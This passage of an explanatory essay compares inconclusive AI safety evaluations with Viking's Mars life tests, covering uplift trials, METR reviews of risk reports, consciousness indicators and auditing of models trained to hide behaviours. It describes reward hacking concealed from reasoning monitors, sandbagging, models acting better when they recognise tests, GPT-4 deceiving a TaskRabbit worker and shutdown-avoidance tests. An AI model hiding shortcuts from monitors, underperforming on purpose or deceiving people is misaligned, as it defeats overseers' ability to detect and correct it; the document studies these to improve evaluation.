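- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

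Hong and colleagues devised the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason for some caution. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so the benefit was not dramatic.

The abstract concludes that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". That is slightly stronger than the main result allows, because the interval includes a rise from 6.6 to 17 per cent, which would be substantial. The body of the paper is more careful, calling the trial underpowered and warning against using it to estimate the worst that the best models could do. It also gives the pooled upper limit of about 2.6, the most useful figure for a policymaker because it makes a fivefold or tenfold average benefit look unlikely. But that limit applies only to typical tasks, to novices with four hours of training in using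 AI, and to models that developers have since replaced.

Anthropic faced a similar uncertainty in May 2025, a month before the trial began, when it released Claude Opus 4. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company said it had not determined whether the model had crossed its threshold for dangerous help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It added the stronger safeguards anyway, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed it. In one test, people using the model scored about two and a half times as high on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people using only the internet.

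The trial's participants used several models, including Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off. Tests involving Opus 4 therefore led to both "we cannot rule it out" and "no significant difference", and both statements were correct. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, and an unclear result can justify a precaution without showing that the danger is real. In an October 2026 reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials". Someone who read only that remark would get the opposite impression from someone who read only the trial's abstract.

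Precautions also have to work. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier that screens for dangerous chemical and biological requests.

### Shortcuts that disappeared from the reasoning

Modern models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a good score without doing the task as intended. A model asked to repair a program might alter the tests so that the broken program passes. If it writes "I'll just change the test", a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch the hack.

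In October 2026 Google published an account of how this signal can fail. During a small training run, unconnected with any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong. Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

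If the model took 100 shortcuts at the beginning, and the features of its solutions are a fair guide to the number, it took 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly acknowledged ones fell by only a tenth, from about 89 to 80. The 61 per cent fall was in vocabulary, not in the number of openly acknowledged shortcuts. Someone who monitored only the vocabulary would have concluded that the model was improving, when it was taking more shortcuts and acknowledging fewer of them.

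In this case, Google's researchers had a second way to look for the same thing, which Viking lacked, because they could examine the solutions as well as the reasoning. In a comparison run from after the reasoning was hidden from the process applying the penalty, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the best explanation for the change, which might otherwise have been an ordinary effect of longer training. The evidence still comes from one small run, and the features that suggest hacking will sometimes appear in honest solutions, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

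The result is better evidence about the monitoring method than about any released model. It shows that a model can take shortcuts without mentioning them, producing a false negative, and that training can make such false negatives more common. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. They also report that Gemini 4 Argon, which Google did release, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. That result belongs under "not detected", and its strength as evidence depends on how often the model recognised the tests.

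Cheng also gives a reason to be cautious about older results. Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures the ability didn't yet exist. A model with that ability could keep incriminating words out of its reasoning, so anyone reassured by Gemini's clean reasoning would now have to give that evidence less weight.

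### Consciousness

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, sets out the best-known method for assessing whether an AI system might be conscious. Training on human writing makes a model's behaviour a poor guide, so the method looks at how systems work inside. It uses 14 indicators drawn from several scientific theories of consciousness. Each indicator is a feature that a conscious system should have if the theory is right. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when a central, limited workspace broadcasts it to many specialised parts of the mind. Its indicators include a limited-capacity workspace and a broadcast that reaches all the parts.

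Butlin, Long and colleagues treat a system with more indicators as a better candidate for consciousness, but they set no number at which it counts as conscious. They also assume, as a working hypothesis, that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. A system could have all 14 indicators and feel nothing if that assumption is false, and a conscious system could lack most of them if the theories behind the indicators are wrong or incomplete. They acknowledge both limits and expect the list to change as the science develops.

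A simple calculation shows how much these assumptions matter. Two readers might assess a system that has every workspace indicator and none of the others. One gives the working assumption a probability of 0.5 and, if it holds, gives global workspace theory 0.3. Setting aside all other routes to consciousness, that reader should put the chance that the system is conscious at about 15 per cent. The other gives the two claims 0.9 and 0.6 and should put it at 54 per cent, even though both readers agree on every fact about the system. The model by Chandaria and colleagues showed the same dependence on assumptions on a larger scale.

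The abstract of the 2023 report says that the analysis "suggests that no current AI systems are conscious". It also says that there are no obvious technical barriers to building one that has the indicators. The main text supports a weaker conclusion, that none of the systems examined was a strong candidate. A reader who remembers only the abstract's first claim and drops the word "suggests" will think that researchers tested AI for consciousness and found none.

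Developers have also begun to publish model welfare assessments, which examine whether a model might have interests that matter morally. Anthropic included one in its system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model tended to avoid harmful tasks when it had a choice, and pairs of copies left to talk to each other often turned to gratitude and spiritual themes. Both patterns might reflect something like preferences, but they might equally result from training that rewards harmless behaviour and a warm tone, with no experience behind them. Anthropic said it was deeply uncertain whether models deserve moral consideration.

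Eleos AI Research, the organisation that Long directs, interviewed the same model and explained the limits of the exercise in *Why model self-reports are insufficient—and why we studied them anyway*. The model's statements about its own consciousness shifted with the framing of the question. The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model, when asked, gave itself a 15 to 20 per cent chance of being conscious. Such a number is easy to repeat and looks like a measurement, but its likelihood ratio is close to 1 if training would produce much the same answer whether or not the model is conscious.

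The consciousness case is the hardest of the four to improve. The biologists could recruit more participants, and Google could repeat its training run, but nobody can test the indicators of consciousness on an AI system that is known to be conscious or agreed not to be, because there is no such system.

### How developers and reviewers word an undecided result

By the end of 2026, METR had reviewed Anthropic's assessments several times, and its wording had become consistent. The first assessment in the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), described the risk from the company's deployed models as "very low, but not fully negligible". In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that the risk was low but pointed out that misaligned reasoning could in theory have gone undetected in the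 tests.

Other reviews dealt with the danger that AI might automate research and development, including the development of better AI. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low, but found the evidence "inadequate to establish this". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, and called it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

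| Date of review | Danger | METR on the conclusion | METR on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude models | Risk low | Tests might have missed misaligned reasoning |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" | Several supporting claims weak without more work |
| May 2026 | Automated research | Agreed that risk was very low | "Inadequate to establish this" |
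| October 2026 | Misalignment | Low, as a best guess | "Far from adequate" for confidently ruling it out |
| November 2026 | Automated research | Risk low | Models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold |

This is better than the Viking team's "impossible to say", because each review gives both an opinion and a judgement of how well the evidence supports it. But readers can easily remember one without the other. They may recall METR's conclusions as five reassuring verdicts in a row, or think that METR rejected the reports because they remember only its comments on the evidence.

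Mowshowitz covered the October review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading includes both METR's criticism and its conclusion about the risk, whereas most retellings of Viking leave out one part of the result. But "affirms" is too strong for a best guess, and "methodology" suggests a technical dispute, when METR's complaint was that the report couldn't confidently rule out the thing it was about.

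The ratings can mislead. As ai.rud.is notes, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, but a reader who sees only the new rating may take "low" as good news. Anthropic also acknowledged that the evidence could still support "very low", so the higher rating doesn't mean it had found a concealed goal.

The word "significant" can also mislead. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, it is a statistical term. A heading in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reads "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", where the word presumably means "large". The heading is worded as a finding of absence, but a reader who stops there can't tell how large an acceleration Google could have detected.

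Some of the evidence isn't public, so outsiders can't check the wording against it. For its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR saw extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". That describes an inconclusive result honestly, but readers can't weigh the interpretations themselves, whereas later chemists could do so with Viking's GC-MS data.

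Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this secrecy does more damage than the lack of outside verification. Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are too general for anyone to confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, Cotra writes, and it is hard to know whether training has simply taught models to do well on existing benchmarks. Cotra wants reviewers to spend less effort judging a company's conclusion and more on publishing evidence that lets others reach their own. Companies have a fair reason to protect some technical details, but the case for publishing evidence is strongest when results don't decide the question, because readers then rely most on the reviewer's judgement.

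### Where the four cases fall

The table sorts the cases by the four outcomes. Two cases need more than one label because the same evidence settles some questions but not others.

| Case | Signal | Main rival explanation or weakness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed goals in Claude models | No severe, pervasive misalignment found; some misbehaviour in tests | Models may behave well because they recognise tests | Inconclusive |
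| AI help for novices in biology | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Too few successes to detect even a doubling reliably | Inconclusive for a modest or twofold benefit; a very large average benefit from mid-2025 models probably absent |
| Unmentioned shortcuts in Google's training run | Silent share rose from 11.2% to 36.4% | Ordinary effects of training, which a comparison run made unlikely | Detected in that run; clean reasoning in other models means only "not detected" |
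| Consciousness | Some indicators present; self-reports that vary with the question | Training on human writing; disputed theories | Inconclusive |

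## Where does the comparison with Viking hold, and where does it fail?

The case for learning from Viking rests on analogy, and nobody has tested whether advice drawn from Viking makes AI reports clearer. Similar difficulties can have different causes, and a lesson from Viking should carry over only where the cause is the same. Each feature of the comparison therefore needs to be checked separately.

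### What the two have in common

Viking's biologists validated their tests on Earth soils and then used them on Mars. AI evaluators likewise check a test on models they understand before applying it to one they don't. This is risky even when the new case is similar to the old ones. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, regard it as well established that a test's error rates change with the setting, for example with the tests patients have already had. In a more extreme example, *Can AI Detect Life?* (Gupta and Adami, 2026) used artificial life, which exists only in a computer, to examine the kind of machine-learning system that scientists have proposed for finding life in samples from space. Such systems classified unfamiliar samples as living with nearly 100 per cent confidence, even when the samples were incapable of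 life, so high confidence does not show that a test still works on unfamiliar material.

In both fields a signal can also have a rival cause that nobody has thought of. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, calculates how much damage this does. Suppose a fraction *f* of planets have a signal produced by life, and lifeless processes produce the same signal with probability *c*. A perfect detector then finds the signal on a planet with probability:

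P(signal) = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − c)

Swapping *f* and *c*, the rates of the two possible causes, leaves the answer unchanged, so if 60 per cent of planets show the signal, life might account for all of it or none of it. An astronomer who assumes almost nothing about how common either cause is would have to survey at least 10,000 planets to have any chance of finding strong evidence for life, while a planned space telescope might examine about 25. The same arithmetic applies to a batch of AI tests in which misbehaviour might come from a bad goal or from confusing instructions.

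Researchers also disagree about what they are looking for. Viking's instruments rested on different ideas of what living things do. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) find that definitions are similarly loose in research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues a misaligned goal. Some researchers count harmful behaviour as scheming even when the model is following an instruction. Others count it only if the model adopts it to reach a goal that the instructions merely hint at, or only if nothing in the prompt encourages it. Two teams could therefore agree on everything that happened in a transcript and still disagree about whether it shows scheming.

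Results in both fields also appear under public pressure and are later repeated without their qualifications. In one well-known story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out robots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that retellings usually leave out the researcher who suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing, which the model couldn't do.

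### How AI systems differ from Martian soil

The differences don't all point the same way. The table gives a judgement of how each one affects an inconclusive result.

| Difference from Viking | Settling the question | Reporting the result |
|---|---|---|
| A model may respond to signs that it is in a test | Harder: good behaviour has an extra explanation | Harder: readers need to know how recognisable the test was |
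| Evaluators can repeat tests cheaply | Easier, unless every run shares the same flaw | Easier: evaluators can give rates instead of single results |
| Developers soon replace the model | Harder: critics have less time to find explanations | Harder: a correct statement quickly goes out of date |
| Researchers can build planted-property models | Easier | Easier: a null result can come with a measured sensitivity |
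| Researchers can inspect a model's internals | Somewhat easier | Mixed: more evidence, but few readers can interpret it |
| Developers often report on their own products | Harder where outsiders can't see the data | Harder: readers have a reason to discount reassurance |
| Release decisions can't wait | Harder: less time to investigate | Harder: readers may mistake a decision for a finding |

Wetting the Martian soil may have changed it, but the soil could not respond to signs that it was in an experiment, whereas a model that recognises an evaluation may behave better in it. This problem can also grow with time, because newer models are generally better at recognising tests, while Martian chemistry has not become more lifelike since 1976. AI researchers can partly address it by making a test look more like ordinary use and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

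AI evaluators have a clearer advantage in being able to repeat their tests. According to JPL's *Viking Search of Martian Life Completed* (1977), controllers switched off the biology instruments on May 28 and 30, 1977, ten months after the first sample, and nobody could add to the 26 incubations. By contrast, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran about 11,600 audits of AI models in *AuditBench*, testing 13 sets of tools on 56 models and running each combination 16 times.

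The short life of AI models partly offsets this advantage. Chemists could reinterpret Viking's results after forty years and still be explaining the soil of present-day Mars. An evaluator who needs two years to explain a strange result may be explaining a model that hardly anyone still uses. Summerfield and colleagues concede that their own historical comparison fails here, because a study with every possible control might appear too late to matter. However, a developer that keeps a copy of an old model can run a new test on exactly the same system, which is impossible with the soil Viking heated.

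### Models with a known secret

AI researchers' greatest advantage over the Viking team is that they can train a model (a planted-property model) to have a known hidden property and check a test against it. Viking's biologists had no Martian organism to check their experiments against.

Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the model under investigation to continue, raised this to 58 per cent.

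Success rates differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. The best tool exposed the secret in 86.6 per cent of runs on these models. Others had learned from conversations demonstrating the behaviour and had received tougher training against confession. The success rate on these averaged 22.2 per cent across all the tools.

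Suppose an auditor starts at even odds that a model has a hidden behaviour, assumes audits never raise false alarms, and finds nothing. If the audit's sensitivity is 86.6 per cent, the chance of a hidden behaviour falls to 0.134 / 1.134, or about 12 per cent. If its sensitivity is 22.2 per cent, the chance falls only to 0.778 / 1.778, or about 44 per cent. Nobody knows which group a goal that arose by accident would resemble, so Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing tools on many kinds of models with planted properties.

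The assumption about false alarms is also doubtful. Every model in the collection had a planted behaviour, so the success rates measure sensitivity, not how often an investigator would wrongly flag a model without one. When one tool altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, their answers often described misalignment they didn't have.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did compare each model that had a hidden behaviour with a matching control that had none. They trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, would then leave out obvious risks. The researchers tried ten ways of prompting the models to reveal the hidden behaviour, with 100 responses for each, and could not tell these five models from the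 controls.

They then trained every model on open examples of the misbehaviour while allowing only about 5 per cent of its adjustable numbers to change. In all five pairs, the model that already had the behaviour learned it faster. The method also worked on a flaw that nobody had planted, in a publicly available model that sometimes claims to have run computer code when it can't run any. After the limited training, the model did this at 64 per cent of the level that unrestricted training produced. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which earlier searches had not found in this model, the figure was zero.

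The Viking team lacked a control like this, one that separates two causes with the same outward signal. But an auditor has to guess the behaviour before writing the examples, much as the biologists had to guess what Martian microbes might eat. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

Controls like these resemble Kipping's proposal that astronomers compare two groups of planets with the same rate of false positives but different rates of life. If 20 per cent of planets in the less promising group show the signal, *c* can't be more than 0.2. If 60 per cent of the other group show it, the formula implies that life produces the signal on between 50 and 60 per cent of those planets. Kipping calculates that 24 per cent of the possible outcomes of a 24-planet survey would then give strong evidence for life, rising to at least half with 76 planets. These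 figures still assume a perfect detector. A planted-property model and its control make a good pair because they differ in little besides the planted property. A model that a company is about to release has no such control. Its predecessor is a poor substitute, because training may have changed both the model's goals and its ability to recognise tests.

### Are planted-property models realistic?

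Klein warned in 1992 that simulated Martian soils might not behave like real ones. AI researchers have the same worry about models deliberately trained to have a hidden property. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a secret rule, such as when to buy a car. The training had also damaged the models in other ways. Their conversation scored 86 per cent as high as the original model's, and the naturalness of their written reasoning scored 47 per cent as high. A different training method repaired much of this damage.

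The damage can make a good tool look poor. In another collection of 19 models, a tool for reading internal activity revealed more about the secret in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. Training on documents can also make a tool look better than it is, by leaving obvious traces in a model's internal activity that a naturally misaligned model might not have.

Access to those internals has so far helped less than expected. In the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues, no tool that inspected or altered the internals did as well as the best prompting tools. On models with the tougher training against confession, such tools lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points on average. They did help in some cases. With one model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, a tool that picks out concepts in the internal activity raised the investigator's successes from one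 in 16 runs to eight. Viking also returned many accurate measurements that nobody knew how to interpret. AI researchers are better placed because they can keep improving their tools by testing them on models whose secrets they know.

### Who reports, and by when

Finding life would have made Viking's experimenters famous, whereas an AI developer usually benefits from finding no concealed goal, so the greater danger in its reports is reading too much into a negative result. Levin and Horowitz, both members of the Viking team, could also disagree in public about data they both had. Outside reviewers play a similar role for AI companies, but they depend on the company for access.

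Some people have the opposite incentive. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that researchers who worry about catastrophic AI may be prone to see scheming in ambiguous behaviour, and that many of the papers on scheming come from a small, close-knit community. This bias can exist alongside the developers' bias, so a reader can face an overly reassuring company report and an overly alarming research paper about the same model.

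The Viking scientists could leave their question open for decades with few practical consequences. A developer has to release a model, restrict it or hold it back, and so must act as if an inconclusive result were either positive or negative. Readers may then infer the finding from the decision. They may assume that a company wouldn't have released a model with a concealed goal, or wouldn't have added safeguards unless it had found a danger, even though the tests settled neither question.

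### Which hidden property?

Consciousness fits the comparison best. Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, separates two difficulties, and both have counterparts on Mars. Calibration means checking stated probabilities against outcomes, such as whether it rained on about 70 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast. Doing this for AI consciousness would require systems already known to be conscious or not. Transfer means applying an indicator from humans and animals to a machine. Even a perfect record in animals would not show that the indicator means the same thing in a computer, so investigators need an extra assumption. Viking's biologists made such an assumption about their heat control.

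*A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) similarly separates a test's error rates on language models from the question of whether its result is about consciousness at all. A test might reliably distinguish two states of a model and still have nothing to do with experience.

One response is to validate tests on creatures that everyone agrees are conscious, then extend them to one new population at a time. Chandaria and colleagues attribute this approach to 2024 work by Bayne and others. Koch would include intermediate systems, such as living nerve cells connected to electronics. Erratic results along the way would make an indicator less credible, but consistent results would still prove nothing about computers. Weak tests can still reasonably change how likely someone thinks consciousness is. But the Viking biologists were better off, because a returned soil sample might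 show cells under a microscope, while no comparable observation would settle whether a machine has experiences.

Concealed goals fall in between. Researchers can plant one in a model and test whether others find it, and Sheshadri and colleagues recount an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found the planted goal. But researchers can't yet show that a planted goal resembles one that arose by accident.

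The comparison is weakest for capabilities, because a model can show that it has one by using it. Only failure leaves the question open, as Viking's results did, since the model may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In another exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, investigators who could only converse with the models could not identify the ones that were sandbagging. After a failure, evaluators can still try further training, which sometimes brings out a hidden skill.

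### What medicine offers

Unclear test results are common in medicine, and researchers have worked out how to count them. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) starts from an older division into three types. An uninterpretable result comes from a test that didn't work properly, for example because the sample was contaminated. An intermediate result gives evidence that falls between positive and negative. An indeterminate result has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it barely changes the probability that the patient has the condition.

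These distinctions are more precise than "inconclusive", and they are useful for AI evaluations. For example, the result of a test that the model obviously recognised may be uninterpretable as evidence about its goals. A model's statement about its own consciousness is probably close to indeterminate.

Shinkins and colleagues also show that a test's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how researchers handle unclear results. In a study of a scan for bladder cancer, 15 per cent of the results were valid but inconclusive. With those results excluded, 99 per cent of patients who tested positive had cancer. The figure fell to 58 per cent when the unclear results were counted as positive, which made sense because missing a cancer is very harmful and those patients would need a further examination anyway. Viking offers no such rule for acting on an unclear result, because no treatment decision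 depended on its findings.

The medical approach depends on a reference standard, the best available way of finding out who has the disease. In AI evaluation, a reference standard can be available for properties deliberately planted in a model and for demonstrated capabilities, but there is none for real concealed goals or consciousness. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of statistical methods, describes tables that include cases where the reference standard is inconclusive, but even these assume that it usually gives an answer.

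Medicine also shows that reporting guidance is easy to ignore. The original STARD checklist of 2003 asked researchers to report how they handled indeterminate results. These can make up as many as 40 per cent of the total, according to the EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*. Shinkins and colleagues found that only 35 per cent of 1,156 studies reported them adequately. After the 2015 update, *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 studies from one radiology journal and found that fewer than one in five explained how they had handled such results.

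### What the ape-language studies offer

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers tried to teach apes language. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see the mistakes of that work repeated in research on AI scheming. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Admirers treated this as an invented phrase, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Then Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to show that his own chimpanzee could form sentences, recorded and counted every exchange. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs they wanted. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

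Unlike Viking, this precedent covers the danger that the tester may produce the signal. Levin couldn't coax the soil into giving off gas, but an evaluator can write a scenario that leaves a model with little to do except misbehave. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control. If a model wavers when told both to finish a task and to shut down, researchers could give it an equally contradictory instruction about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as much, the result may have little to do with avoiding shutdown. They also criticise a study of cheating at chess for counting some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, when the model might just have been playing badly.

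Many AI evaluations will have less clear results than the ape-language research, where Terrace's recordings largely explained away the apparent evidence of language. The comparison could therefore lead someone to expect better controls to explain away every sign of misalignment. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim this, and say they want better methods because the risk deserves to be taken seriously. Since they wrote, models have broken into real computer systems during tests, so invented scenarios no longer account for all the worrying behaviour.

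Summerfield and colleagues also reject the idea that a catastrophic risk justifies accepting weaker evidence of scheming. This is consistent with counting unclear cancer scans as positive, because the medical rule is about what to do next. A doctor can order another examination after an unclear scan without diagnosing cancer. Similarly, a developer can restrict a model while still reporting that its tests were inconclusive.

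## What should a report of an inconclusive evaluation say?

An evaluator who can't tell whether a model has a hidden property still has a lot to report. The Viking scientists knew most of what their readers needed, but they spread it over press briefings, engineering documents and separate papers, and some of it never reached the public. The template below is a proposal that nobody has yet tested on readers, based on what went wrong and occasionally right in the Viking case.

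| What to report | What happened with Viking |
|---|---|
| The measurement, apart from its interpretation | "Positive" meant that a result had met a criterion, but readers took it to mean life |
| The criterion set in advance, and the reason for any later change | The team set its rule aside after a result had met it, which Levin and Straat thought unfair |
| The test's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and the cases they come from | Klein called a false positive extremely unlikely on the strength of tests on Earth soils |
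| Rival explanations that survive | Chemists had barely begun to look for lifeless causes, so the lack of a good one was easy to over-read |
| Conflicts between tests | Many people treated the search for organic molecules as a verdict on the other experiments |
| Instrument faults and corrections | The 1977 paper that combined the Pyrolytic Release runs did not discuss the leaking counter |
| Where the raw records are | Surviving data let chemists reopen the question, and missing data still hamper them |
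| Dissenting readings, with reasons | "Impossible to say" left out which explanation each scientist favoured |
| What would settle the matter | Klein told Congress that a milder heating test could rule out living organisms, and it didn't |
| A summary sentence that stays accurate when quoted alone | Klein gave the finding in one sentence and the caution in another |

### Filling in the template

In their reanalysis of the Pyrolytic Release experiment, Spacek and colleagues separate what Viking measured (radioactivity in Peak 2), what the designers meant it to represent (new organic matter) and what could have caused it (microbes or minerals).

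An evaluator can do the same for a model that passes a test for sabotage. The measurement is that the model disabled no safeguards in 60 trials. The evaluators regard disabling a safeguard as a sign of a concealed goal. But a model with no such goal, or one that recognised the trials as tests, could have produced the same record. One way to check the statement of the measurement is to ask whether people who disagree about what it means would all accept it, as Levin and Horowitz could have accepted Viking's counts per minute.

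STREAM, a standard for reporting how AI systems perform on tests of chemical and biological knowledge, is already a good model for reporting the criterion. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) want developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In their invented example, a score below 60 per cent is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, while a higher score is only some evidence that the model has it, and more testing is needed. A developer who writes this down before the test warns readers that a higher score will leave the question open.

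Viking's planners could have added to their rule that the heat control worked only if reactive chemicals in the soil survived 160 °C. When the Gas Exchange experiment then pointed to unfamiliar oxidants, Klein would have been applying the rule as written, and Levin would have had less reason to feel cheated.

Evaluators often have to adjust a test while running it, for instance because the model misunderstands the instructions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, recommends recording each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results.

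When a test finds nothing, the most useful figure is the share of real cases it would miss. OpenAI's report on its o3 model shows the problem with leaving readers to guess. On a test of virology troubleshooting, o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 per cent. OpenAI had used a version in which each question has one correct answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the models on the harder version that the test's designers recommend, where a model has to pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. Scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling that hid o3's improvement.

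A list of the remaining explanations is more useful if the evaluator also says which control is relevant to each one and how hard anyone has looked for others. When two tests conflict, readers need to know whether a single cause could explain both results, as an oxidant might explain Viking's.

Evaluators should report faults in the same document as the results they affect. McCaslin and colleagues give credit only for information in the model report itself, so that nothing important gets lost between documents. The leaking counter was lost in this way. The Viking team handled another fault better. It left a fourth Utopia run out of its totals and explained that a valve had apparently failed and let the gas escape before the count. An AI evaluator might similarly have to report how many refusals an automated grader mislabelled and what the result was before the correction.

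Raw records are harder to share because some are dangerous to publish. A transcript may explain how to defeat a model's safeguards, and developers may train later models on published test questions, which spoils the test. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department, suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party that publicly vouches for them. If the result is inconclusive, the evaluator should also keep the transcripts, the settings and a copy of the model, because the right explanation may be one nobody has thought of yet.

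A dissent is useful only if it comes with reasons. In another of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, three of eight team members disagree with a risk rating. One is worried about observations that the main score didn't capture, another thinks the testers needed four to six more weeks to imitate a determined attacker, and the third expects the model's abilities to improve sooner than the team forecast. Readers can consider each of these reasons, whereas a report that said only "some reviewers disagreed" would just have added to their doubt.

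The evaluator should name a test that would settle the question and write down beforehand what each explanation predicts. Klein's milder heating test could not distinguish fragile microbes from fragile chemicals, because both would have caused the same drop. Levin and Straat's proposal to test the mirror-image forms of a nutrient separately was better. For consciousness, the report should say that nobody currently knows of a test that would settle the question.

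### An invented example

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model, Heron, has a concealed goal. The evaluators first try their test on 40 other models. The test flags 12 of the 20 models in which they planted a concealed goal and 2 of the 20 they believe to be clean, so its sensitivity is 60 per cent and its false-positive rate is 10 per cent. They then run the test on Heron, and it doesn't flag the model.

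A reader who thought beforehand that there was a 10 per cent chance of a concealed goal can imagine 1,000 models like Heron, of which 100 have one. The test misses 40 of those 100 and correctly passes 810 of the other 900. Among the 850 models it doesn't flag, 40 have a concealed goal, or about 4.7 per cent:

P(goal | no flag) = (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.047

That calculation assumes that the test catches naturally arising goals as often as planted ones. If it catches only 20 per cent of the natural ones, it misses 80 of the 100, and the chance after the test is 80 out of 890, or 9.0 per cent, so the result hardly changes the reader's estimate.

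Readers may start from a probability other than 10 per cent, so the developer should also publish the likelihood ratio, which is 0.44 with the measured sensitivity and 0.89 with the pessimistic one. A more suspicious reader who started at 50 per cent would end at 31 or 47 per cent, respectively.

Twenty models is also a small sample. A standard 95 per cent interval for 12 out of 20 runs from about 36 to 81 per cent. With the false-positive rate held at 10 per cent, the reader who began at 10 per cent would end between 2.3 and 7.3 per cent. The interval accounts for chance variation in which planted models the evaluators built, but not for the possibility that planted goals are easier to find than natural ones. That possibility is the larger worry, and building more of the same models wouldn't reduce it.

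The evaluators could have worked out before testing Heron that neither outcome would settle the question. A flag would have raised the chance of a concealed goal to 40 per cent with the measured sensitivity, or 18 per cent with the pessimistic one. Evaluators should report this kind of limit in advance, because a flag would otherwise look like a discovery.

Suppose the developer also gives Heron 60 independent opportunities to sabotage its work, and it takes none of them. This doesn't show that the rate of sabotage is zero. If Heron sabotaged a fraction *p* of such trials, the chance of seeing no incidents would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper limit:

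p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

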